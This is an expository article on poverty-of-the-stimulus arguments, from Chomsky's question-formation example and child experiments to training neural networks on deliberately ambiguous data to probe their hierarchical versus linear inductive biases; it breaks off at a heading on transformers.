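# Poverty-of-the-stimulus experiments as evidence about language model inductive biases

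## The argument about children and the idea of an inductive bias

A poverty-of-the-stimulus experiment shows a learner examples that fit two or more rules equally well, then tests it on new cases where the rules give different answers, to see which rule it adopted. Since the examples don't favour any of these rules, the learner's choice reflects something about the learner. Researchers now run such experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because the examples that developers train them on often fit more rules than the one the developers had in mind. The reasoning originally comes from the study of how children learn to speak. The linguist Noam Chomsky developed it from the 1960s onwards and in 1980 named it the argument from poverty of the stimulus. The stimulus is the speech a child hears, and it is poor in that it leaves open some questions about grammar that adult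 speakers nevertheless all answer in the same way.

Chomsky's usual example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?", a speaker moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "will") to the front. A child who hears many sentences like these could arrive at either of two rules. The hierarchical rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary, which depends on the sentence's grammatical structure. The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary, which depends only on word order. When a sentence has only one auxiliary, both rules give the same question.

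The hierarchical and linear rules produce different questions from a sentence that Chomsky used in 1975 and that Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, takes as the model case: "The man who is tall is in the room." The subject contains a relative clause, "who is tall", with its own auxiliary. The hierarchical rule produces "Is the man who is tall in the room?" The linear rule produces "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which English speakers reject.

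### The steps of the argument

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, complained that none of the many writers who cited the argument had stated it. Later authors have stated it, and the version below follows Pearl, in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, and Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*.

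1. A learner has to find the right rule in a space of hypotheses, meaning all the rules it could in principle adopt.
2. The data that reach the learner fit several of those rules and do not eliminate the wrong ones.
3. Learners all arrive at the same rule anyway.
4. So something other than these data steers them towards it, and they had that something before they met the data.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when the training data support both equally. "Bias" doesn't imply prejudice or error here, since a child learning English needs a bias towards the hierarchical rule.

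Any learner that generalizes must have some bias, because no finite set of examples rules out every alternative rule. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, point out that simple questions are also compatible with fronting the last auxiliary, the auxiliary that most closely follows a noun, or the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. In "The man is tall", the auxiliary is the third word, so the prime-number rule gives the right question. A sentence whose auxiliary is the fourth word would rule that out, but anyone could then propose a new rule that makes an exception for the fourth word. A learner with no preference among these rules would have no basis for forming a question from a new sentence and could only repeat what it had already heard.

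Probability theory gives the same point in one line. Write H for the hierarchical rule, L for the linear rule and D for the data. Bayes' rule then says

P(H | D) / P(L | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | L)] × [P(H) / P(L)].

The left side is how strongly the learner favours H after seeing the data. If both rules make the data equally probable, the first factor on the right equals 1, and the learner ends with the same preference it started with.

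"Equally probable" is a stricter condition than "compatible with both". Suppose one rule allows twice as many sentences as another, and each rule makes all the sentences it allows equally likely. Every observed sentence that both rules allow then doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule, so ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024. Pearl describes this as the size principle. A statistical learner can therefore learn a good deal from data that are compatible with both rules. This doesn't affect the question example, because both rules turn any statement with one auxiliary into the same single question.

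### Some bias, or an innate bias for language

By itself, the argument supports only the weak conclusion that children have some bias, which hardly anyone disputes. Chomsky drew the much stronger conclusion that the child's mind starts with the instruction "Construct a structure-dependent rule, ignoring all structure-independent rules", rather than learning it. His conclusion requires two more claims, that the bias is innate and that it is specific to language.

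As Pearl stresses, a prior bias is not necessarily innate. A child may bring to one grammatical problem a preference learned from earlier experience. That earlier learning also needs an explanation, and the chain has to end in something innate, since kittens hear the same speech and learn no language from it. Even Chomsky's opponents agree on this much. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose theory of language learning is among the best-developed alternatives to Chomsky's, assumes innate abilities for recognizing patterns, directing attention and reading other people's intentions.

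The main dispute is over whether any of children's innate equipment is specific to language. Dupre reconstructs Chomsky's argument as follows. The linear rule requires a child only to keep track of word order, an ability people use in many other tasks, while the hierarchical rule requires notions such as "main clause" and "subject". A child with only general learning abilities should therefore try the linear rule first and make the resulting mistakes. If children never make those mistakes, they must start with assumptions about grammar. The argument is weakest in its premise that general learning favours word order. It fails if a child can learn categories like "subject" from ordinary speech, or if some general preference happens to favour hierarchical rules. Pearl notes that the burden of proof is also uneven, because Chomsky's side needs only one piece of innate linguistic knowledge, while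 the other side has to show that children can do without such knowledge in every case.

### The test with children

It is hard to tell from children's everyday speech whether they avoid the linear rule. If the sentences that distinguish the rules are rare, someone who had learned the wrong rule might go years without a chance to reveal it, a difficulty that Pullum and Scholz raise against Chomsky. An experimenter can instead create situations that call for such sentences. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, did this with thirty children aged from three years and two months to five years and eleven months, in two age groups of fifteen.

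Each child asked a Jabba the Hutt doll questions. One experimenter controlled the doll, and the other gave instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." This wording conveys the content of the question without fronting an auxiliary, so the child could not copy the question's word order. The children made only two errors on three warm-up sentences such as "The girl is tall", for which the rules give the same question. The six test sentences that followed had a relative clause in the subject.

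Of the children's 168 responses, 40% were ungrammatical (62% in the younger group and 20% in the older). The younger children correctly turned "The boy who is unhappy is watching Mickey Mouse" into a question two times in three, but managed "The boy who was holding the plate is crying" only about one time in six. The argument depends on the kind of mistake they made. Among the 67 ungrammatical responses, 39 had an extra auxiliary ("Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?") and 15 broke off and started again ("Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?"). None had the form that the linear rule produces, "Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", even though the children made so many errors that they had ample opportunity to make this one.

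The result is clearer evidence against the linear rule than for the hierarchical one. In five of the six test sentences both auxiliaries were "is", so a doubled auxiliary does not show which one the child had copied to the front. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment to investigate these errors. They also report an alternative explanation that the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested to them. Relative clauses usually carry information that the listener already has, and a child who never moved words out of such clauses would have given the same responses. A sentence like "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball" could distinguish the two accounts, but the study had no data on sentences of that kind.

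Another possibility is that children avoid the error because it produces word pairs that hardly ever occur in English, such as "that watching" or "who smoking". A learner could avoid these pairs without any notion of a clause. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, note that simple recurrent networks, small neural networks that process a sentence one word at a time, also avoid the error by using surface patterns in their input.

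### How often children hear the deciding sentences

Crain and Nakayama measured what children had learned, but not what they had heard by then. Two kinds of evidence could have helped the children. Direct evidence comes from examples of the tested construction that settle which rule is right, such as "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Indirect evidence comes from related constructions that make one rule more plausible without settling which is right. For example, the statement "The man who is tall is in the room" shows that "the man who is tall" can fill the same slot as "the man", so sentences must have parts larger than words, but it does not show how to form a question.

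Even direct evidence that decides between two specific rules leaves most other hypotheses open. The linguist Robert Freidin observed that a question like the one about the tall man shows that the main-clause auxiliary can be fronted, but not that fronting the other auxiliary is forbidden. A learner who heard it could still believe that any auxiliary may move.

Chomsky held that a person could live "much or all of his life" without meeting such a sentence. Pullum and Scholz searched a corpus of the Wall Street Journal and found the first after reading fifteen questions. They estimated that about 1% of questions are of this kind, counting those with words like "where" and "how", which also front an auxiliary. From published figures on family talk, they calculated that a child with relatively little exposure hears 10 million words by the age of three. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5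 million utterances, of which some 30%, or 750,000, are questions. If 1% of those are of this kind, the child hears 7,500 of them. If the 1% estimate were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750.

Pullum and Scholz knew that newspapers are a poor guide to what toddlers hear, and they also cited three deciding sentences from a recording of a two-year-old called Nina, among them "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" Legate and Yang replied that this recording has the most such sentences of the 56 in the collection. They counted the deciding sentences in all of Nina's recordings and in those of a second child, Adam. For comparison, they took another choice that English-speaking children settle at around three, that sentences need a spoken subject. The deciding evidence for that choice is sentences with an empty "there", as in "There is a problem".

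| Speech to children, as counted by Legate and Yang | Sentences | Deciding sentences | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina, question rule | 46,499 | 14 | 0.030% |
| Adam, question rule | 20,372 | 4 | 0.020% |
| Random sample, spoken subjects | 11,214 | 140 | 1.2% |

None of the eighteen sentences in the first two rows is a yes/no question; all begin with a word like "where" or "what". Legate and Yang reason that if two yes-or-no choices get settled at the same age by learning from examples, the examples should be about equally common. They are not: Nina heard the deciding questions at one fortieth of the rate of the "there" sentences. (The paper sets this ratio beside a figure of 0.068%, but that is the share of Nina's questions. The ratio holds only for the share of all sentences.)

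The two sides' numbers are closer than their tone suggests. Nina's rate, applied to 2.5 million utterances, gives about 750 deciding sentences by the age of three, which is Pullum and Scholz's cautious figure. Yang and colleagues have since put the share of such sentences at 0.22% in a corpus meant to resemble children's input, about three quarters of it transcribed speech and the rest simple written text. This share is seven times Nina's rate but less than a fifth of the comparison figure.

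Researchers still disagree about how many examples are enough, and corpus counts cannot settle this. Legate and Yang's comparison rests on the assumption that the two choices are equally hard. A child who already favoured hierarchical rules, for whatever reason, would need fewer examples, so the mismatch supports some sort of bias but doesn't show that it is innate or linguistic. The counts also leave out indirect evidence. Experimenters can train a language model on text with the deciding sentences removed, which they could not do with the speech a child hears, and this allowed them to turn the argument into an experiment.

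### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The most common form of training is next-word prediction. The training procedure gives the model a stretch of real text and changes the parameters slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection of text, often many times.

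Multiplying the probabilities word by word gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

This lets an experimenter test a model's grammar without instructing it. The experimenter takes a minimal pair, a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one respect, and checks to which of them the model assigns a higher probability. An example is "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and "Is the man who tall is in the room?" Yang and colleagues score their models on such pairs.

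Developers usually train a model in stages. They first pretrain it on a large general corpus, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of a particular behaviour, such as answering questions politely. Any preferences the model learned in pretraining act as an inductive bias when fine-tuning begins. As in Pearl's account of children, a bias can exist before a particular stage of learning without being innate.

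Training also involves chance, because the parameters start from random values and the examples usually arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so repeating a run with the same seed and set-up should produce the same model. Runs that differ only in their seed can generalize differently, just as two children in the Jabba experiment could make different mistakes, so a single run may not show how models trained this way typically generalize. Yang and colleagues trained each of their neural networks with three seeds.

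## Building training data that two rules explain equally well

An experimenter who writes the training data can leave out every sentence that would distinguish the two rules, so nobody has to estimate how many of them the learner met. Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, introduced this approach in experiments with adults and named it the poverty of the stimulus method. English speakers learned a made-up language game in which "k" at the start of a word sometimes becomes "ch". One group heard the change before the vowel of "cape", so that "kayna" became "chayna", and heard no words with "k" before the vowel of "keep". The second group heard the change before the vowel of "keep" and no words with "k" before the vowel of "cape". After 32 examples, including fillers, both groups played the game with both vowels. The first group extended the change to the vowel of "keep",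 but the second group did not extend it to the vowel of "cape". Wilson attributes this difference to a bias towards exchanging sounds that are easy to confuse, as "k" and "ch" are before the vowel of "keep".

Wilson's participants already spoke English and may have brought some of that knowledge to the game, whereas a neural network can start without any earlier experience. To test the question rule, Frank and Mathis (2007), in *Transformational Networks*, trained a simple recurrent network to read a statement and then write out either the same statement or the corresponding question. The 100,000 training examples included no questions formed from statements with a relative clause in the subject. Later experiments on sentence transformations have largely used the same design.

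Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, put the requirement in general form. Call the two rules C₁ and C₂. For every training input x with answer y,

C₁(x) = C₂(x) = y,

and for at least one held-out input x,

C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x).

In practice, experimenters include only inputs for which the two rules give different outputs in the generalization set, so that each of the model's answers is evidence for one rule, the other, or neither.

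### The question task, string by string

Most later work builds on the version in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) and *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). The two competing rules are to move either the main clause's auxiliary or the first auxiliary.

A small grammar generates the sentences. In the 2018 version, a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A noun phrase is a determiner and a noun ("my yak"), alone or with a prepositional phrase ("by the zebra") or a relative clause ("who does fly"). Prepositional phrases cannot contain other prepositional phrases, and relative clauses cannot contain other relative clauses, so the number of sentences is finite, but 66 words are enough for more than 10¹⁵ of them. The sentences are grammatical but implausible, which is useful with pretrained models because their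 output might otherwise reflect common word combinations from pretraining. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) uses improbable sentences for this reason.

Each input ends with a cue word. DECL (for "declarative") means the network should copy the sentence, and QUEST means it should turn the sentence into a question.

| Input | Correct output | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| the newts do see my yak by the zebra . QUEST | do the newts see my yak by the zebra ? | training |
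| the newts do see my yak who does fly . QUEST | do the newts see my yak who does fly ? | training |
| the newts who don't fly do see my yak . DECL | the same sentence | training |
| the newts who don't fly do see my yak . QUEST | do the newts who don't fly see my yak ? | generalization set only |

In the first two rows, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one, so both rules give the correct question. The second row's sentence has two auxiliaries, and the one to move is not the last, so examples like it eliminate the rule "front the last auxiliary". The two rules give different questions for the bottom row, where a network that follows the linear rule would answer "don't the newts who fly do see my yak ?"

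The copying example in the third row uses the same sentence as the bottom row, but nothing moves, so it can't distinguish between the rules. It is there to show the network that subjects can contain relative clauses. Without such examples, the training data would be good evidence that they can't, and a failure on the generalization set might reflect only the strangeness of the input. About a quarter of the training examples in the 2018 data were of this kind. The program that built the set randomly assigned each generated sentence to be copied or turned into a question, then dropped any sentence assigned to become a question if its subject contained a relative clause.

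McCoy and colleagues excluded two kinds of withheld sentence from the generalization set. The first repeats an auxiliary, as in "the newts who do fly do see my yak", where both rules put "do" first. The second has one singular and one plural auxiliary, such as "does" and "do". A network could get those right merely by choosing the auxiliary that agrees with the subject.

Experiments usually use 100,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation, 10,000 for the ordinary test and 10,000 for the generalization set, as in Mueller and colleagues and *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025). The 2018 study had 120,000 training sentences, and the 2020 study lists 10,000 validation examples. Experimenters use the validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. It has the same ambiguity as the training set, so these decisions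 do not directly reward either rule. Choosing settings by their score on the generalization set would select for one rule, so the results would partly reflect that choice rather than the model's own preference.

The test set contains new sentences of the types that the network trained on. It shows whether the network has learned to copy and to form questions at all, so the experimenter should check it before the generalization set. McCoy and colleagues (2020) disregarded network designs that got fewer than half of the test sentences entirely right. DuSell and Cotterell used a threshold of 90% for their main results.

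### Three more tasks on the same plan

A network might choose the main clause's auxiliary for a reason specific to questions, such as the frequency of certain word sequences. A network with a general bias towards hierarchical rules should also choose them in other tasks. McCoy and colleagues therefore added tense reinflection, in which the network turns a past-tense sentence into the present tense. Mueller and colleagues added passivization, which turns an active sentence into a passive one, and German versions of questions and passives. The table gives a deciding input for each of the three tasks that later work still uses alongside English questions.

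| Task | Deciding input | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense reinflection | my zebra by the yaks swam | my zebra by the yaks swims | my zebra by the yaks swim |
| Passivization | her yak by her zebras amused her newt | her newt was amused by her yak by her zebras | her zebras were amused by her yak |
| German questions | dein Rabe, der gegessen hat, kann feiern | kann dein Rabe, der gegessen hat, feiern? | hat dein Rabe, der gegessen, kann feiern? |

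English past-tense verbs like "swam" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so in tense reinflection the network has to choose between the singular and plural forms of the present-tense verb. Under the hierarchical rule, the verb agrees with its subject, and under the linear rule, it agrees with the nearest noun before it. The training set includes present-tense answers only when both rules produce the same verb form, as in "my yak swims". Examples where the network just copies a past-tense sentence can include "my zebra by the yaks swam", because "swam" would be the same whichever noun it agreed with.

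The training data fit two rules for passivization, fronting the object and fronting the second noun phrase. Prepositional phrases in training attach only to objects, so the object is always the second noun phrase. In the sentences that distinguish the rules, a phrase such as "by her zebras" attaches to the subject, which makes the object the third noun phrase. The linear rule, fronting the second noun phrase, doesn't specify what happens to the third. The designers' version deletes it, so the original object is missing from the output.

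The German question in the table comes from "your raven, which has eaten, can celebrate". German negation stays in place when the auxiliary moves, so German has no pair like "do" and "don't" to tell two auxiliaries apart. Mueller and colleagues instead used two different verbs, "haben" (have) and "können" (can). The German strings also have commas around relative clauses, unlike the English strings, so "front the auxiliary outside the commas" is another rule that could produce the right answer.

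### What counts as following a rule

The strictest measure is whether the whole output matches a rule's prediction word for word, but networks rarely pass it on sentences of a withheld type, whichever rule they prefer. In the 2018 study, the best design got 13% of the questions exactly right. Networks leave words out, repeat them or confuse similar ones, and most of these errors have nothing to do with the choice of rule.

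The linguist Bill Idsardi suggested to Frank and Mathis that they look only at the first word of the question. An English yes/no question begins with the moved auxiliary, so this word is enough to tell the two rules apart. This check has since become the standard measure for question formation. The equivalent for passivization is the second word, the noun in the fronted phrase, and for tense reinflection it is the form of the main verb.

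The whole output and the first word can give opposite impressions of the same network, because forming a question takes two steps. The network has to front one auxiliary and delete one later in the sentence, and it may follow different rules in each step. For "his newt who can giggle could swim", the hierarchical rule gives "could his newt who can giggle swim" and the linear rule gives "can his newt who giggle could swim". One type of network often produced "could his newt who giggle could swim" instead. It fronted "could", following the hierarchical rule, but deleted "can", following the linear rule. McCoy and colleagues sorted the outputs of 100 networks of this type by which auxiliary the network had fronted and which it had deleted.

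| Share of all outputs | Deletes the first auxiliary | Deletes the second auxiliary | Deletes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fronts the first auxiliary | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| Fronts the second auxiliary | 24% | 3% | 21% |
| Fronts another auxiliary | 4% | 0% | 2% |

In all these sentences, the second auxiliary belongs to the main clause. The fronted word matches the hierarchical rule in 48% of outputs and the linear rule in 11%. When both the fronting and the deletion must match, the linear rule fits 7% of outputs and the hierarchical rule 3%. The remaining 35% of outputs did not fit this scheme. The comparison with children is also mixed. The most common mistake in the Jabba experiment was deleting neither auxiliary, but none of those children fronted one auxiliary and deleted the other.

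DuSell and Cotterell found the same conflict in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They measured the probability it assigned to each answer, which is more informative than checking only its top answer. The top answer alone would not distinguish a network that gives two answers 51% and 49% from one that gives the first answer 100%.

| Average probability over five runs | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
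|---|---|---|
| Correct first word | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Correct whole output | 0.5% | 11.2% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives how often the transformer completed each question after producing its first word. It completed the linear question about a third of the time after starting with the linear rule's auxiliary, but completed the hierarchical question less than 1% of the time after starting with the hierarchical rule's auxiliary. The network therefore looks hierarchical when scored only on the first word and linear when scored only on whole outputs. More accurately, it leans towards the right auxiliary but hasn't learned the rest of the operation. Even that lean is uncertain, since the first-word score had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the five runs.

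A third option is to compare the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair, which doesn't require the network to write anything. However, rare word pairs such as "that singing" can reveal which sentence is ungrammatical, which is also a problem for the test with children. Frank and Mathis raised this objection to an earlier experiment in which the psychologists John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word and reported that it handled questions with relative clauses correctly. A program that looks only at the preceding word could have done the same, but it fails on a slightly wider range of questions, so the remedy is to vary the sentences in the pairs. First-word scores avoid the problem because the network has to produce an auxiliary before any of the words that would sound odd.

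Researchers can also compare the probabilities that a network assigns to the two rules' outputs for the same input. DuSell and Cotterell report the logarithm of the ratio of the hierarchical output's probability to the linear output's, which is positive when the hierarchical output is more probable. This measure is informative even when the network seldom writes either output in full, but it can be misleading. On English passivization, the transformer's average was −19, or odds of more than a hundred million to one for the linear sentence. Yet both sentences had probabilities that round to zero, and in its actual outputs the transformer moved the hierarchical rule's noun to the front more often than the linear rule's (53% against 20%). The linear sentence in the table of tasks is three words shorter than the hierarchical one, which alone tends to make it more probable.

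Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest measuring how easily a network takes to each rule when it gets the chance. After the ambiguous training examples, the experimenter reveals further answers that follow one rule, a few at a time, and retrains the network after each step. Before each new answer is revealed, the experimenter records how improbable the network finds it. The total is the description length,

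L = −Σ log pₜ₋₁(yₜ | xₜ),

where pₜ₋₁ is the network's probability after the first t − 1 steps. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with the other rule, and the rule with the smaller total is the one that the network is biased towards.

Their simplest test of hierarchy shows the advantage of using description length. They trained networks on only four strings, such as "aaaabaaaa", for which the answer is "b". The hierarchical rule gives the middle letter, and the linear rule gives the fifth. Of 100 runs of one recurrent network, 5 followed the middle-letter rule perfectly on longer and shorter strings and none followed the fifth-letter rule, so counting runs did not give a clear result. The description lengths were 31 for the hierarchical rule and 62 for the linear one, a large and statistically reliable difference. Measuring description length requires a great deal of retraining,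 which is easy with four examples and much harder with 100,000.

### How a design fails

Finite data always fit more than two rules, as Legate and Yang's prime-number rule showed. A third rule does little harm if its answers on the generalization set differ from those of both intended rules, because if a network follows it, the scores for the two intended rules add up to less than 100%. Mueller and colleagues checked for this before calling their networks linear. They counted how often each network moved the first auxiliary, instead of assuming that it did so whenever it failed to move the main one, and the two shares added up to about 100%.

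Something other than the two rules clearly influenced Frank and Mathis's network. The probability it gave the right auxiliary was almost zero whenever that auxiliary was "can", and also depended on which auxiliary stood in the relative clause. Neither rule mentions particular auxiliaries. The average probability over all the sentences was 45%, which hides these differences and could suggest an even split.

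A third rule that agrees with one of the two on every test item is harder to detect. In the letter task, a network could give whichever letter occurs least often in the string. That letter is "b" for "aaaabaaaa", "aabaa" and any other string of "a"s with a single different letter, "b", in the middle. This rule depends on letter counts rather than structure, but it would get a perfect hierarchical score on this generalization set. The experimenter cannot detect such a rule from the scores, and has to think of it and add strings for which the two rules give different answers, such as "abbba".

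The withheld evidence can also enter the training data through another task. McCoy and colleagues trained a single network on questions and tense reinflection together, to test whether clear evidence for a hierarchical rule in one task would influence the other. When tense was the ambiguous task, the share of correct verbs rose from 4% to 17%. When they added "do" and "did" to the tense sentences to make them resemble the question data, it rose to 99%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that this apparent transfer of a general lesson about hierarchy was probably spurious, because the question data included copying examples like "my zebras by the yak do read". In that example, "do" agrees with "zebras" and not with the nearer "yak", which is direct evidence for the tense rule.

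The ordinary question task also contains agreement of this kind, but there it is only indirect evidence. In the 2018 study, all six network designs fronted the main auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("do" and "does") than when they did not ("can" and "will"). In these experiments, "ambiguous" means only that the training set has no direct evidence, so two studies with different amounts of indirect evidence may reach different conclusions about the same network. If the network is pretrained, the experimenter also has to consider what the pretraining text contained.

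Finally, a network may be unable to produce the right output under any rule. The ordinary test catches the worst cases. One hybrid network in the 2020 study got no test sentence entirely right, yet it put the main auxiliary first in 90% of the generalization sentences, which on its own would look like a strong hierarchical bias. In DuSell and Cotterell's experiments, a common type of recurrent network got 0.3% of the test questions right and gave each of the two auxiliaries a probability of 49.7%, so it had learned little more than that questions start with an auxiliary.

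A model can score well on its test sentences and still fail on the withheld ones because they require an output of an unfamiliar shape. Frank and Mathis's network did well on its test sentences but never produced a question with a relative clause in the subject. It usually produced a well-formed question of a type it had been trained on instead. They suspected that it had learned a grammar of permissible outputs, which blocked the right answer even if the network had in some sense computed it. English passivization has the same weakness. The hierarchical answer ends in "by her yak by her zebras", and no passive sentence in the training set has a prepositional phrase in that position. Even the pretrained models of Mueller and colleagues tended to drop the extra phrase, although they usually fronted the correct noun.

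A control experiment can show whether a network is capable of following both rules. McCoy and colleagues trained networks on question data that included examples where the two rules give different results. In one dataset these examples all followed the hierarchical rule, and in another they all followed the linear rule. Both a standard recurrent network and one built around sentence structure produced the correct first word every time on either dataset. The differences between them after training on ambiguous data therefore reflected a bias toward one rule rather than an inability to learn the other. This control tested only the first word, so a study that scores whole outputs needs a control that scores whole outputs.

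The German passivization task has a flaw that is easy to miss. German marks a noun phrase's role by case, which shows in the endings of determiners and some nouns. DuSell and Cotterell point out that the second noun phrase in the training sentences is always a direct object and therefore accusative, as in "Ihr Esel unterhielt meinen Salamander" ("Your donkey entertained my salamander"). In the generalization set, the second noun phrase follows a preposition and is dative, as in "bei meinen Dinosauriern" ("near my dinosaurs"). A network could have learned to front the accusative noun phrase, or it could have failed to turn a dative noun phrase into a subject because it was never trained to. Either way, it would avoid the linear answer without any bias towards hierarchical rules.

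The scores are consistent with such a flaw. DuSell and Cotterell's plain transformer fronted the correct noun 99.7% of the time in German, against 53% in English. The languages differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that case was responsible. But it weakens an earlier interpretation by Mueller and colleagues, whose small recurrent network had scored 44% on German passives and 5% on English ones. They took their higher German scores as support for the idea that visible case endings help networks learn hierarchical rules. The endings may have helped by making the linear rule fit the training data poorly.

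DuSell and Cotterell also found that some answers in the generalization set were wrong, with "der Löwen" instead of "der Löwe" ("the lion") as the subject of the sentence. They corrected these errors, but the mismatch in case remained, and they left the task out of their main results. A new version could use prepositions that take the accusative, such as "ohne" ("without"), so that the second noun phrase would have the same case in the training and generalization sets.

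## Comparing architectures trained from scratch

An experimenter can change one part of a network and train it again on the same ambiguous data. If the new network learns a different rule, across enough seeds to make chance an unlikely explanation, the changed part contributed to the bias. The networks in these comparisons start from random parameters, so none of their bias comes from pretraining.

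### Recurrent networks

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues compared six designs on the question task. Each has an encoder, which reads the statement one word at a time and compresses it into a list of 256 numbers, and a decoder, which writes the answer from that list. The designs use one of three recurrent units, the component that updates the numbers after each word. One is the simple recurrent network that Frank and Mathis had used. The other two, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM), add gates, which are learned controls over how much old information to keep. They tested each unit with and without attention, which also gives the decoder a weighted sum of the encoder's states at every word.

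McCoy and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds on data with auxiliary agreement and 100 on data without it, for a total of 1,200 networks. Only the GRU with attention showed a strong preference for fronting the main clause's auxiliary. The GRU without attention and most of the LSTMs fronted the first auxiliary nearly every time. Simple recurrent networks had no clear preference and often produced an auxiliary that was not in the input sentence.

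McCoy and colleagues trained small classifiers to recover facts about a sentence from the encoder's final state. The classifiers could identify the main auxiliary in all the GRUs and LSTMs, including those that followed the linear rule, so those networks had not simply failed to find it. The GRU with attention stood out because the classifiers could not reliably recover the sentence's second or fourth word from its final state. Its advantage may therefore have come from ignoring word order rather than from representing structure better. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner can arrive at the hierarchical rule without a built-in restriction to such rules.

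A 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues made this result look much less general. They distinguished two kinds of attention. With location-based attention, which they had used in 2018, the decoder sets its attention weights without using information about the words they will apply to. With content-based attention, the weights also depend on the encoder's state at each word. They again trained 100 networks of each design and added the tense task.

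The table gives the median share of generalization sentences in which a network produced the hierarchical rule's auxiliary or verb form. It leaves out the simple recurrent network without attention, which failed the ordinary test. The last four rows list designs that involve sentence structure in some way.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, location-based attention | 43% | 0% |
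| Simple recurrent, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, content-based attention | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 1% | 0% |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 5% | 5% |
| GRU, sentences with brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, right-branching trees | 5% | 7% |
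| Tree network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The GRU with location-based attention still favored the main auxiliary, but it never made the verb agree with the subject when another noun was nearer. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the GRU has no general hierarchical bias and that something about the question task produced its earlier success. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because each task compares the hierarchical rule with only one alternative. "Agree with the nearest noun" may be easier to learn than "front the first auxiliary", because that noun is often right next to the verb. A weak hierarchical bias could therefore be enough to outweigh the first-auxiliary rule but not the nearest-noun rule.

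Details with no obvious connection to grammar can also determine which rule a network learns. Switching from location-based to content-based attention moved the simple recurrent network towards the hierarchical rule and the GRU away from it. Scores for the simple recurrent network with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90% across random seeds.

McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM to a single line of arithmetic. An LSTM updates its memory c by

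cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ,

where g is new information between −1 and 1, and the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1. The gates can both be close to 1, so c can keep growing, and an LSTM can use it to count words. Counting words amounts to tracking linear position. In a GRU the two weights always add up to 1, which keeps the memory between −1 and 1. When McCoy and colleagues divided both of the LSTM's gates by their sum, to give it the same restriction, its score on questions with location-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the restriction from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

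### Networks built around a tree

The ordered-neurons LSTM is designed to encourage hierarchy. It orders the numbers in its memory and never updates a later one more strongly than an earlier one, which creates something like a tree of longer-lasting and shorter-lasting information. Its training doesn't include the structure of any sentence. It scored 5% on both tasks, so a designer's intention to build in a bias is not evidence that the network has it.

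The tree network receives each sentence's structure explicitly. Its encoder starts with the words and combines neighbouring parts into a vector (a list of numbers) for the phrase they form, until one vector represents the whole sentence. Its decoder does the reverse, splitting each phrase's vector into vectors for its two parts until it reaches single words. With the correct trees, this was the only design that preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It also produced 69% of the withheld questions exactly right, while every other design in the 2020 study scored close to 0%. Using the tree only to read the statement was not enough, since a version with a tree encoder and an ordinary decoder fronted the main auxiliary only 13% of the time.

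The tree network had two advantages, its architecture and the information in the correct trees. McCoy and colleagues separated them with the two controls in the table. In the first, an ordinary GRU received the correct structure as brackets in its input and output, as in "[ [ my yak ] [ does giggle ] ]". The brackets helped somewhat on questions but not on tense. In the second, a tree network given right-branching trees, which join each word to everything after it regardless of grammar, behaved like an ordinary GRU. The tree network's results therefore required both the architecture and the correct trees.

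The tree network is therefore an incomplete answer to the argument about children, who hear sentences without trees attached. McCoy and colleagues suggest that children might infer the trees from intonation or meaning before they learn to form questions. In that case, the bias would lie partly in whatever leads children to the right trees.

### Transformers

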